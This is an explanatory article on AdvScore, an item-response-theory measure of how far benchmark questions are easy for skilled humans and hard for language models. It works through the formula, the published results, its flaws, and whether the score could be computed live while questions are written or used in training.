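# Using adversarial benchmark scores while building benchmarks and while training models

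## What is an adversarial benchmark score, and what is proposed for it?

A benchmark is a set of questions used to test AI models, and a model's score is its average mark across them. An adversarial benchmark contains questions that people tend to answer correctly and models tend to get wrong. An adversarial benchmark score measures how far a question, or a whole dataset, has that property. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such score, AdvScore. The paper ends with two suggestions, neither of which it tested: computing the score while people are still building a benchmark, and integrating it into model training.

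### Why benchmarks stop being informative

As Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, people mainly use benchmark results to rank models on leaderboards and to track a model's progress during training. Both uses depend on questions that separate better models from worse ones. Once almost every model answers almost every question correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and a new result provides little information.

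Benchmarks can saturate quickly. The makers of GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests from 2018, thought it was beyond the methods of the time, but it saturated within a year. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recount this in *Dynabench*, which presents a platform where people write questions to fool a live model. By 2021, models had also passed humans on the leaderboard of GLUE's harder successor, yet models with superhuman benchmark scores still failed on simple challenge examples. Kiela and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests, whose questions contained accidental biases that made them easier than the real task.

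A benchmark can also fail to measure progress without being saturated. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks and found that eight of them had a gap, spanning at least a tenth of the difficulty range, that contained no questions. A model that improves only within such a gap may score almost the same as before.

### Hard for models, easy for people

Writing harder questions is not a sufficient remedy, because a model can fail a question for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. The question may be vague, its answer key may be wrong, or it may ask for something so obscure that hardly anyone knows it. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "adversarial" for any input that makes a model fail. Sung and colleagues use it more narrowly, for questions that skilled humans consistently answer well but models do not, which is what they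 mean by "human-grounded".

One example question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of the acronym BRICS stands for. The human answer was "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia", which is an intermediate step. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two defensible answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi, depending on which Georgia the writer meant, so we learn little from a model's failure on it. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is clear but hard for both people and models.

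The narrower sense excludes some work that is called adversarial. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewrite competition mathematics problems so that models do worse on them, and call the result adversarial. They state that their measure of difficulty concerns models, not human cognitive effort. The rewritten problems may well be harder for people too, in which case they are not adversarial in Sung and colleagues' sense.

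### Three ways to score a question

The simplest measure is the fooling rate, the share of submitted questions that a model gets wrong and that people confirm as valid. Writers submit questions, the model (called the "model in the loop") answers them immediately, and other people check the ones it got wrong. Kiela and colleagues, who call this the validated model error rate, reported values from 33% for a task on whether one sentence follows from another to 44% for hate speech detection. They cautioned against comparing these rates across tasks because the writing interfaces and the models in the loop differed.

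A fooling rate measures how often particular writers fooled a particular model, and a stronger model would have produced a lower rate. It also provides very little information about how well people would do on the same questions. Confirming that a question has a correct answer doesn't show how many people would have found that answer unaided.

The raw gap is the difference between the success rates of a group of people and a group of models on the same question. Sung and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. Humans were right 66.7% of the time and models 8.3%. That gap of 58 percentage points makes the question look like an excellent adversarial one, even though the sky has several colours and the question does not specify which part the writer meant. The accepted answer is "orange". Some of the gap may reflect human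 skill that a better-written question would also measure, and some may be luck in matching the answer key.

A success rate cannot settle this because it doesn't include who succeeded. Strong players will mostly answer "Who founded Tbilisi?" correctly, and weak players will mostly get it wrong. Success on the Georgia question depends much less on skill, yet both questions could have the same success rate. Sun and colleagues object to average failure rates in model benchmarks for a similar reason, arguing that a question's difficulty depends on how capable the failing models are as well as how many fail.

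Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses this missing information. The input is a table with a row for each answerer and a column for each question, filled in with right and wrong. A fitting procedure then estimates the skill of every answerer and the properties of every question together, from the pattern in the table. People and models can share one table, which puts their skills on one scale. The two-parameter version of IRT gives the chance of a correct answer as

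p = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the skill of the answerer, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An answerer whose skill equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance. (Many other papers use θ for skill and b for difficulty, and the appendix of the AdvScore paper swaps β and θ, so the symbols need care.)

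If a question has difficulty θ = 0.5 and discrimination γ = 2, a person with skill β = 1 has a σ(1) chance of answering correctly, about 73%, and a model with skill β = 0 has a σ(−1) chance, about 27%. If only the discrimination changes, to γ = 0.2, the chances become about 52% and 48%. The gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 5 because the outcome now hardly depends on skill. Ambiguous questions tend to have low discrimination in the fitted model. The simpler one-parameter version, which both Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues use, has no separate discrimination for each question, so it cannot identify ambiguous questions this way.

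AdvScore builds on the two-parameter model. Its main component is the margin μ, the modelled probability that skilled humans answer correctly minus the same probability for skilled models. Disagreement among expert humans lowers the score, and higher discrimination raises it.

A drawback of the two-parameter IRT model is that it gives each answerer a single skill number for all questions. If the skilled models in a study have a higher average skill than the skilled humans, the formula gives the models a better chance on every question, including those on which the humans did better. Something like this seems to have happened with Bamboogle, a set of short two-step questions. One asks for the founding date of the university where scientists discovered plutonium. Humans were right 45.2% of the time and models 16.7%, but the question's AdvScore is −0.365, which marks it as easier for models.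 Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading, but the cases could also be evidence that using one skill number per answerer hides a real human advantage on that kind of question.

### The two proposals

So far AdvScore is a measure for finished datasets, and one sensible use is to find out when a dataset has become outdated. Sung and colleagues did this for four datasets with models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four against the 2020 model, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2, a fact-checking dataset, have had negative scores since 2022.

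In one sentence of their conclusion, Sung and colleagues propose two further uses for AdvScore. They write that using it while people are still building a benchmark "can aid in evaluating the robustness of the models", and that making it part of how models are trained "can improve their adaptability to real-world applications". The paper has no method or experiment for either use. It does not specify who would answer the draft questions, how many answers a usable score needs, or where the score would enter training. AdvScore is a property of a question, given a population of humans and models, and does not grade individual answers.

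Sung and colleagues did not try the first proposal when they built their own dataset, AdvQA, although they present AdvScore as a motivation for building it. They explain in a footnote that AdvScore is a post-hoc metric and that they did not compute it during construction. Five expert trivia writers produced 399 questions with an interface that displayed live answers from two small language models, DistilBERT and T5, and results from retrieval systems. Editors and players then removed the flawed questions, which left 182. Sung and colleagues calculated each writer's AdvScore only after the writers had submitted their sets, and they paid prizes of $500, $250 and $100 to the top three.

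The writers knew about the prizes in advance, so the score may have influenced what they wrote. The experiment had no comparison group of writers without that incentive, so it cannot show what difference the incentive made. A live version would also need expert-level human answers to compute the score, and Sung and colleagues list the difficulty of getting these as a limitation. They suggest that models might help identify promising questions, which would reduce the human work.

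### Robustness and adaptability

The two proposals have different aims. A robust model keeps its accuracy when someone deliberately chooses hard inputs, or when the inputs differ from its training data. Sung and colleagues do not define adaptability, but the abstract of Sung's dissertation, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (2025), may suggest what they mean. In it, Sung criticizes systems that do well under controlled conditions but fail in open-ended, ambiguous or shifting ones. For an experiment, adaptability could be defined as better performance on new kinds of question, from new writers or settings, that were not used to train or select the model.

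A model can be robust without being accurate. Li and colleagues measure robustness by the performance drop rate, the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses on the rewritten problems. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 72%, losing a fifth of its accuracy, and another falls from 40% to 38%, losing a twentieth. The second model is more robust by this measure, but it is much less accurate on both sets of problems, so it would be a poor choice for an unfamiliar job.

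Training can also raise a model's score on adversarial questions without improving its performance elsewhere. Kiela and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which models trained only on adversarially collected questions, which writers had aimed at a model's weaknesses, became worse at ordinary ones. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds kept their performance on ordinary questions or slightly improved it.

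The two proposals need different evidence. Computing AdvScore during construction is meant to produce a better test, so it could succeed without any model improving. Evidence for the training proposal would have to show improvement on questions outside the set that supplied the scores. If a model trained on high-scoring questions then answered more of the same writers' questions correctly, that would be welcome but weak evidence of adaptability.

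### Has anyone tested either proposal?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of either proposal, by Sung and colleagues or anyone else. AdvScore is the third chapter of Sung's dissertation, and the table of contents lists no training experiment in that chapter. Four of the five AdvScore authors also worked on a later study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which teamed 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents. They wanted questions on which humans and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses, and they used plain average accuracy to compare how hard those questions were for humans and for AI. The paper mentions AdvScore in its related work.

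Other groups have done work close to these proposals. BenchFill, a method by Sun and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite existing questions towards a target difficulty. A panel of models answers each rewritten question, and BenchFill estimates the question's difficulty from their answers to guide the next round of rewriting. The method therefore uses IRT during construction, and the difficulties of its questions came close to their targets. But only models answer the questions, so BenchFill can't use the gap between humans and models to guide the rewriting.

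On the training side, Li and colleagues used 35 models' answers to 2,000 mathematics problems to build a ranker that predicts which of two problems is harder. They then used the ranker as a reward in training a model to rewrite problems, and they offer more than 10,000 of the rewritten problems as training data. *Ask-E* (2026) also describes training a question writer, to hit a difficulty range set by two other models. *LiveRAG* (2025) includes IRT estimates for its 895 questions so that developers can train systems at different difficulty levels. All three deal with difficulty, but a question can be difficult without being easier for people than for models.

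*AUDITA* (2026), a dataset of questions about audio, already applies the two-parameter model to compare humans with AI systems, and describes IRT as an increasingly common way to find gaps between them. Combining human answers of that kind with live estimation, as in BenchFill, would come fairly close to the construction proposal. Testing the training proposal would still require training a model on questions chosen by their AdvScore and evaluating it on questions from other sources.

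## How is AdvScore calculated, and what does it reward?

A question's AdvScore combines the margin μ between skilled humans and skilled models, the disagreement δ among expert humans, and a measure of discrimination, κ. All three come from a fitted two-parameter model, in which a human or model of skill β correctly answers a question of difficulty θ and discrimination γ with probability σ(γ(β − θ)). The actual answers affect the score only through the skills, difficulties and discriminations estimated from them, which explains several of the score's odder properties.

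### The formula, step by step

The first step is to decide whose skill counts. Sung and colleagues take the fitted skills of all the humans who answered and call everyone above the average "skilled". Humans more than one standard deviation above the average are the experts. Skilled models are the ones above the average model. (Where the researchers had picked people as experts in advance, they skipped this filter.) The average skill within each skilled group then stands for the whole group. Call these two numbers β_H for humans and β_M for models. The margin is the difference between their modelled chances of answering correctly:

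μ = σ(γ(β_H − θ)) − σ(γ(β_M − θ))

The formula then divides the margin by 1 + δ, where δ measures disagreement among experts. The fitted model estimates each expert's chance of answering the question correctly, and δ is the average distance of these chances from their mean. If three experts have chances of 80%, 90% and 100%, the distances are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so δ is about 0.07.

The last component is item information, a standard quantity in testing theory. It measures how much we learn about an answerer's skill from seeing whether they got the question right. For an answerer whose chance of being right is p, it equals γ²p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, because we learn very little from an outcome we could have predicted. Sung and colleagues add up the information over all possible skill levels to get a total T, then convert T to a value between 0 and 1 with κ = 1 − exp(−T).

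For this IRT model the total has a very simple value. The slope of the curve of p against skill is γp(1 − p), so the information at each skill level is γ times the slope. As skill runs from very low to very high, p climbs from 0 to 1, and therefore

T = ∫ γ²p(1 − p) dβ = γ ∫ dp = γ

So κ = 1 − exp(−γ), which is γ on a different scale and doesn't depend on difficulty. Anyone can recover γ from a published κ as −ln(1 − κ). A κ of 0.93 corresponds to a γ of about 2.7, and a κ of 0.22 to a γ of about 0.25.

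The full formula is

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) · (1 + κ)

Sung and colleagues made κ a multiplier so that a question with high discrimination but a small margin would not score well. Multiplying by 1 + κ can almost double a score, but dividing by 1 + δ can remove at most a third of it, since δ cannot exceed 0.5. Among the individual questions for which the paper prints δ, the division removes at most about 13%.

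Suppose the skilled humans have an average skill of 1, the skilled models have an average skill of 0, and three experts have skills of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The table compares two questions of difficulty 0.5, one with high discrimination and one with low discrimination.

| | γ = 2 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans' chance | 73% | 54% |
| Skilled models' chance | 27% | 46% |
| Margin μ | 0.46 | 0.07 |
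| Disagreement δ | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| κ | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| AdvScore | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| AdvScore if the models' skill is 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

The first question scores about nine times as high as the second. Discrimination affects the score twice, through the margin, which is about six times larger for the first question, and through κ.

In the last row, the models are more skilled than the humans, and both scores are negative. The question with high discrimination now has the worse score, because 1 + κ enlarges a negative margin just as it enlarges a positive one. Disagreement now raises the score, because dividing a negative margin by 1 + δ moves it closer to zero. So AdvScore rewards discrimination and penalizes disagreement only when the humans are more skilled than the models.

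### The published results

Sung and colleagues fitted the model to answers from humans and ten AI systems dating from 2020 to 2024. The systems were DPR, a 2020 retrieval system and the oldest of the ten, three OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, four Llama models, one Mistral model and Command R+.

| Dataset | AdvScore | μ | δ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
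| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The paper's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, but its table gives 0.09, which is almost certainly right. With the other values in the row, a margin of 0.09 gives a score of about 0.14, which is within rounding of the published score of 0.13. A margin of 0.13 would give about 0.20. A chart in Sung's dissertation also shows a margin of 0.09.

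AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues made themselves, scores well above the other datasets. But different people answered the different datasets. AdvQA's human answers came partly from eight teams of three or four trivia experts, who played live tournaments against models, and partly from online crowdworkers. Bamboogle's came from 165 crowdworkers. A dataset gets a higher AdvScore if stronger humans answer it, so some of the gap between AdvQA's 0.31 and Bamboogle's −0.21 may reflect who answered the questions.

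The choice of models matters in the same way, because a model counts as "skilled" if it is above the average of the models in the study. Suppose four models have skills of −2, −1, 0 and 1. Their average is −0.5, so the last two count as skilled, and their average skill is 0.5. If we drop the two weakest models and the other skills stay the same, only the best model is above average, so the average skill of the skilled models rises to 1. Against humans with a skill of 1, the margin falls from positive to zero, although no model has improved.

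With ten models, the skilled group may contain only about five. Sun and colleagues chose 12 models spread evenly across the range of ability and let each attempt a question up to 32 times. Their leave-one-out analysis suggested that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates, but they were fitting the simpler one-parameter model. Sung and colleagues give no margin of error for any AdvScore, so it is hard to know whether a value like FM2's −0.07 differs reliably from zero.

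Sung and colleagues calculated yearly scores from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out, and AdvQA's score declined least. They attribute the fall in Bamboogle's score to its simple two-step questions. They suggest that FM2's score fell because models either became better at fact-checking or had seen similar questions in training.

The early scores in this series rest on very few models, with only DPR listed for 2020 and only a version of GPT-3 added for 2021. A single model cannot be above its own average, so the 2020 scores must depend on some exception that the paper doesn't describe. AdvQA's smaller decline may be partly because it is the newest of the four datasets. Its questions date from spring 2023 and TrickMe's from 2019, so models had less time to encounter AdvQA's questions in training data. The series ends in 2024, so we can't assume that AdvQA is still adversarial for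 the models of 2026.

### Every question in a dataset gets the same sign

Three further properties follow from the formula, although Sung and colleagues do not derive them. The first concerns the sign of the score.

The fitting procedure uses a prior (a starting assumption about plausible values) that only allows positive values of γ. When γ is positive, higher skill means a better chance of a correct answer on every question. The sign of the margin therefore depends only on which skilled group has the higher average skill, not on δ or κ, so it is the same for every question in a dataset.

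Sung and colleagues report that all the AdvQA questions had positive scores. The formula would have produced this result for any dataset on which the skilled humans outperformed the models, but the paper treats it as a fact about the questions and analyses which topics and tactics raised the scores.

The same rule gives the Bamboogle question about plutonium a negative score, −0.365. The paper's table lists a margin of 0.285 for this question, which is the difference between the two success rates, but working backwards from the score with the formula gives a modelled margin of about −0.21. The fitted model therefore predicted that the skilled models would be about 21 percentage points ahead, while the humans in the study were 28 points ahead.

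One published number contradicts this rule. FM2 has a negative average margin, yet the paper lists a margin of +0.02 for an FM2 statement about the marriage of Henry I. This is probably an error. A margin can't exceed γ/4 times the skill gap, because γ/4 is the curve's steepest slope. The table lists a κ of 0.01 for this statement, so γ is also about 0.01, and a margin of 0.02 would require a skill gap of 8. The prior for skills has a standard deviation of 1, so a gap that large is extremely implausible. A TrickMe question in the same table would require a gap of more than 4.

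Within one dataset the group skills are constants, so a question's AdvScore depends only on its difficulty and discrimination. The fitting procedure estimates both without using information about which answerers are human. Suppose a group of humans and a group of models have identical skills. All the humans get question A right and all the models get it wrong, while the reverse happens on question B. The two questions get the same fitted difficulty and discrimination, and therefore the same AdvScore. This is a serious limitation for a score meant to find questions that are easy for people and hard for models. It also affected the prizes for AdvQA's writers. If one fit covered all their question sets, one set could beat another only on difficulty and discrimination.

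The average score over a dataset is more reliable than the scores of individual questions. Sung and colleagues plot a separate distribution of skills for each dataset, so if models do badly across AdvQA, their fitted skills on AdvQA fall and the human margin over them grows. The dataset's score then reflects a real human lead on the dataset as a whole, but we can't use the scores to identify which questions produce that lead.

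### The best difficulty is halfway between the groups

For a given γ, the margin is largest when the difficulty is midway between the two group skills, at (β_H + β_M)/2. Making a question slightly harder lowers each group's chance of success, p, at a rate of γp(1 − p). The margin stops growing when the two rates are equal, which happens when the humans' chance of success equals the models' chance of failure.

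In the worked example, the midpoint is 0.5, and a question of that difficulty gives skilled humans a 73% chance of answering correctly and skilled models a 27% chance. With the same γ of 2, a question of difficulty −0.5 would give skilled humans a 95% chance and skilled models a 73% chance. Its margin is 0.22, less than half the first question's 0.46. Yet Sung and colleagues define an adversarial question as one that skilled humans consistently answer correctly, and the second question fits that definition much better than the first, which more than a quarter of skilled humans would miss.

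The margin almost disappears for very easy and very hard questions. It is 0.04 when skilled humans answer correctly 99% of the time and skilled models 95%, and also when the chances are 5% and 1%. The conflict with the definition shrinks as discrimination or the skill gap increases. The humans' chance at the midpoint reaches 95% when γ times the skill gap is about 6, compared with 2 in the example.

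The midpoint also moves as models improve. If the models' skill rises from 0 to 0.8 while the humans stay at 1, the best difficulty rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the largest possible margin at γ = 2 falls from 0.46 to 0.10. A writer who wants a high score therefore has to write harder questions for a smaller reward, and these questions will be harder for people too.

### The disagreement penalty misses the questions it is meant for

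δ is meant to catch ambiguous questions. Sung and colleagues reasonably expect such questions to divide the experts. But δ measures the spread of the experts' modelled chances of answering correctly, not whether their answers differ.

Suppose the answer key for "What is a capital of Georgia?" accepts only Atlanta, and half the experts say Atlanta while half say Tbilisi, regardless of skill. This is the most disagreement a question can produce. If the fitted γ is close to 0, as Sung and colleagues expect for an ambiguous question, the model gives every expert the same chance of being marked correct, about 50%. The spread of these chances is 0, so δ is 0 and there is no penalty.

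A clear question that separates good experts from very good ones gets a large δ. If the three experts from the worked example face a question of difficulty 2 with γ = 2, their chances of answering correctly are 27%, 50% and 73%, and δ is 0.15. With γ = 0.3, δ would be 0.025. So δ tends to grow with discrimination, at least for questions hard enough to challenge experts. On very easy questions, δ eventually shrinks again as discrimination rises, because every expert's chance approaches 100%.

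The published figures fit this pattern. Across the four datasets, δ rises with κ, from 0.01 for FM2 to 0.03 for TrickMe to 0.08 and 0.11 for the two datasets with a κ of 0.93. The five Bamboogle questions with published values rank in the same order by δ as by κ. So do the four AdvQA questions, except for one near-tie (δ is 0.106 at a κ of 0.963 and 0.102 at a κ of 0.983).

Ambiguous questions do not always get a low γ. When they do, the margin is small and κ adds little, so they score badly even without the δ penalty. But the question about the sky in *The Ninth Wave* has a κ of 0.963, which means a γ of about 3.3. Sung and colleagues attribute its modest score of 0.188 to its high δ, but dividing by 1.106 only lowered the score from 0.208. The score is low mainly because the modelled margin is about 0.11, compared with a raw gap of 0.58. Sung's dissertation illustrates ambiguity with a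 question about the country with the world's largest desalination plant, and that question has a κ of 0.98.

A likely cause is the way the two-parameter model handles questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. For an answerer of average skill (β = 0) to have only a 5% chance of answering correctly, γ times θ must be about 2.9. With a low γ of 0.3, the difficulty θ would have to be nearly 10. That is practically impossible under the prior, which concentrates difficulties within a few units of 0, so the fitted γ has to be larger. A question with vague wording or a wrong answer key can therefore look highly discriminating just because almost nobody matched the key. The strength of this effect depends on the prior for γ, whose settings Sung and colleagues do not give.

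Measuring disagreement by the experts' actual answers would be a simple improvement. On the Georgia question, this would show two common answers although the answer key lists only one, and an editor could then fix the key or rewrite the question.

### Questions that favour one group

The problem with signs is a version of differential item functioning (DIF), which test designers have long studied. DIF occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. In its simplest form, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) explains, the question's difficulty is shifted by a constant amount for one group.

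School examiners usually look for DIF because it may be a sign of unfairness. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias, since a question can favour one group for a legitimate reason. For an adversarial benchmark, DIF is closer to the goal, because a question that models find harder than equally skilled humans do has DIF against models.

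We can account for it by giving each question a shift Δ that applies only to models, so that their chance of answering correctly becomes σ(γ(β − θ − Δ)). AdvScore in effect assumes Δ is 0 for every question. In the worked example with γ = 2, the models had a skill of 1.5 and the score was −0.27. If the question has a Δ of 1.5, the models' chance drops from 88% to 27%, the humans' chance stays at 73%, and the margin is +0.46 again. A question like the one about plutonium could then have a positive score even in a dataset where models are generally stronger.

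One standard test for DIF fits a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from the answerer's estimated ability and group. If group membership improves the prediction after accounting for ability, the question has DIF.

There are two difficulties in using this for AdvScore. One is that the average shift can't be estimated from the dataset alone. If every question were 1 unit harder for models, the answers would look exactly the same as if the models' skill were 1 unit lower. Researchers get around this with anchor questions, which they assume are equally hard for both groups. An adversarial dataset is a poor source of anchors, so humans and models would also have to answer some ordinary questions.

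The other difficulty is the small number of models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* compared stronger and weaker students on an exam and found significant shifts on two questions, one of them by 76.6 on the log-odds scale. A shift of 3 on that scale turns a 50% chance into 95%, so 76.6 is not believable. Estimates like this typically appear when everyone in one group gets the same result. With ten models that would happen often, because on some questions all ten will pass or all ten will fail.

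Differential item functioning (DIF) among language models can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard the same questions are for models in English and in other languages. It found significant DIF in 48% of the tested questions on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty would change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points if that chance were otherwise 50%. If translation alone shifts difficulty this much, assigning each question a single difficulty for both humans and models seems optimistic. No published study seems to have tested for DIF between humans and language models answering the same questions.

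### Would several skills solve the problem?

Another fix is to model each answerer as having more than one skill. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model called CAIMIRA. Gor and Boyd-Graber co-wrote both that paper and the AdvScore paper, which recommends more advanced IRT models of this kind for analysing what makes questions adversarial.

CAIMIRA describes an answerer by five skills and a question by five difficulties and five relevance weights. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. The chance of a correct answer is

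p = σ(r₁(s₁ − d₁) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅))

where s, d and r are the skills, difficulties and weights. When we compare two answerers on the same question, the difficulties cancel, and whoever has the higher weighted average of skills has the better chance. Suppose humans have a skill of 1 at interpreting indirect clues and 0 at recalling history, and models have the reverse. A question with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on these skills favours the humans, and one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 favours the models. If both questions have difficulties of 0, the chances are 69% and 55%, first in the humans' favour and then in the models'. So one dataset can contain questions of both signs.

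This only works if each group is better than the other at something. Gor and colleagues fitted CAIMIRA to more than 300,000 responses by 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems. Humans did best on what they call abductive recall, where the clues are indirect and avoid naming anything. The larger language models often beat humans on questions about historical events, where it is clearer what information is missing.

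The human advantage may be smaller than it looks. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined many players into groups of 5, 10 or 15 and took each group's majority answer. Such groups often do better than their individual members. They note that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual humans on the difficult abductive questions. They warn that the questions had been public since 2011, so models may have seen them in training.

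CAIMIRA would solve the sign problem for broad types of question but not for single questions. It calculates a question's weights from the question's text, the answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page, so a new question needs no responses before it gets weights. But questions with similar texts get similar weights, and if humans beat models on one of them for a reason that isn't apparent from the text, the fitted model won't capture that. The plutonium question resembles many other two-step questions in Bamboogle, so it might well keep its negative sign. A separate shift Δ for each question could capture the exception if enough humans and models had answered it.

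Using CAIMIRA would also make κ meaningless, because CAIMIRA has nothing that corresponds to a low γ. Each question's weights on the five skills add up to 1, so raising all five of an answerer's skills by 1 has the same effect on the log-odds of every question, and no question can be insensitive to skill in general. The older multidimensional version of IRT avoids this by giving each question a separate positive discrimination for each skill, with no fixed total, so an ambiguous question can have low values on all of them. Gor and colleagues rejected it partly because different combinations of skills and discriminations can fit the same answers equally well.

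Either model would require a new definition of a skilled group, since someone can be above average in one skill and below average in another. An AdvScore based on several skills would have to specify which skills count, and these could differ from question to question.

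## Could the score be computed while the questions are being written?

Software can do almost all of the AdvScore calculation while a writer waits, but the score also depends on human answers. A new draft has none, and a reasonably precise estimate for a single draft takes about a hundred. Live scores are much more practical for batches of questions.

### What AdvQA's writers saw

People writing questions for AdvQA got live feedback, all of it from models. A writer chose a target answer, such as Apple Inc., and the interface displayed that answer's Wikipedia page beside the draft. As the writer typed, two retrieval systems searched sentences from 1,000 popular Wikipedia pages for passages matching the draft, and a third model ranked the results. If the target answer ranked first, the draft had failed to fool the system, and the writer could rephrase it. The small language models DistilBERT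 and T5 also guessed the answer. The interface highlighted the words that most affected a guess. In Sung and colleagues' example, replacing the word "company" was most likely to change the prediction.

Of the ten systems used to compute the published AdvScores, only the retrieval system DPR also gave writers feedback in the interface. Sung and colleagues chose DistilBERT for its speed. They describe both small models as comparatively strong for spring 2023, but GPT-4 came out that March, so a writer could see DistilBERT fail on a question that GPT-4 would have answered easily.

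Information from human players came only after the questions were drafted. Players flagged flawed questions in tournaments that started with 30 questions each, and flagging and editing together removed 54% of the submissions. The AdvScores used to award the prizes also came too late to help anyone improve a draft.

Dynabench, the platform Kiela and colleagues built, also gives some feedback live and some later. The writer immediately sees the model's answer, the probabilities it assigned, and how much each word contributed, and can explain why the model might have failed. Other people check the questions later, but their checks do not measure how many people would have found the intended answer.

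That omission matters more as models improve. Kiela and colleagues describe an earlier project, "Beat the AI", in which writers wrote questions to fool models of different strengths. When the models were stronger, writers took longer to produce each valid question, and people did worse at answering them. Writers who see only whether a model fails can easily end up with questions that are hard for everyone.

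### A procedure for live scoring

There seems to be no published live version of AdvScore, but most of the parts exist. One could work like this:

1. Before the writing starts, a group of people and a panel of models answer a set of finished questions. An IRT fit gives each of them a skill β, and the organisers freeze these values. The set should include anchor questions, which make the two groups' skills comparable.
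2. When a writer saves a draft, the panel of models answers it several times. If the best models keep getting it right, the writer can revise it before any person spends time on it.
3. An editor checks the draft for errors and ambiguity. People from the calibrated group then answer it without help, and a prediction fills the gap until enough answers arrive.
4. The software estimates the draft's difficulty θ and discrimination γ from the answers so far.
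5. The writer sees a score with a range around it. At first the range will usually include zero.
6. From time to time, the organisers refit the skills and all the questions together, because a new model can change every existing score.

BenchFill, the question-rewriting method by Sun and colleagues, already does a simpler version of the fourth step. It keeps the skills of its models fixed and looks for the difficulty that makes their answers to the new question most likely. If model j has skill β_j and answers correctly c_j times in K_j attempts, BenchFill chooses the θ that maximizes

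Σ_j [c_j log σ(β_j − θ) + (K_j − c_j) log(1 − σ(β_j − θ))]

This is a search for one number, so it takes almost no time. AdvScore would add γ as a second unknown.

Because the fit treats human and model answers alike, the software could produce an AdvScore for a draft question that no person has answered. It would estimate θ and γ from the models' answers and then insert the humans' average skill. The score would be misleading because it would look like a comparison with people while assuming that they find the question exactly as hard as equally skilled models do. Writers of adversarial questions are trying to write questions that people find easier than those models do.

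A live version of the score should therefore use a separate difficulty for models, based on the shift Δ from the previous section, and estimate the human difficulty from human answers.

### How many human answers a draft needs

Suppose we already know the discrimination of a draft and the skills of n people, and each person has a chance p of answering correctly. The standard error of the estimated difficulty, which is its typical distance from the true value, is

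1/(γ√(n·p(1 − p)))

Each answer contributes γ²p(1 − p), the item information from the previous section. The standard error is one over the square root of the sum of these contributions.

AdvQA has 1,839 human answers for its 182 questions, or about ten per question. (The figure is about 14 if this total excludes the 780 tournament answers, which is unclear.) At γ = 1 and p = 0.5, ten answers give a standard error of 0.63, which is very large on a scale where the standard deviation of skill is about 1. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 answers per question.

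| Human answers | Error in difficulty, γ = 1 | Error in difficulty, γ = 2 | Error in humans' chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 16 points |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |

All the rows assume p = 0.5, and the last column is in percentage points. Higher discrimination reduces the error in difficulty but not the values in the last column, which the margin depends on. A small error in θ changes the humans' chance of success by γp(1 − p) times as much. If we multiply this by the standard error of θ, the γ cancels and we get √(p(1 − p)/n), the ordinary sampling error of a percentage. IRT can correct for who happened to answer, but the error still depends on the number of answers.

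Suppose eight out of ten skilled people answer a draft question correctly. The usual 95% interval for their true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If skilled models succeed 20% of the time, the margin could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.74.

Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Suppose the true γ is 1 and the answerers' skills are normally distributed around the draft's difficulty, with a standard deviation of 1. The information about γ from one answer is (β − θ)²p(1 − p), which averages about 0.14, so ten answers give a standard error of 0.83. Estimates of 0.17, which would suggest an ambiguous question, and 1.83, which would suggest an excellent one, are both within one standard error of the true value. With ten answers, the writer could hardly tell from a live score whether a draft was ambiguous.

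Getting 100 answers for each of AdvQA's 399 drafts would mean collecting 39,900 answers, more than 20 times as many as Sung and colleagues collected for the dataset. They paid crowdworkers a little over $10 an hour, so at half a minute per answer the total cost would be around $3,300. Recruiting enough people may be a bigger obstacle than money. AdvScore needs skilled people, who are harder to find, and someone who has seen one version of a question can't give a fresh answer to the next. A writer who tests five versions therefore needs five separate groups.

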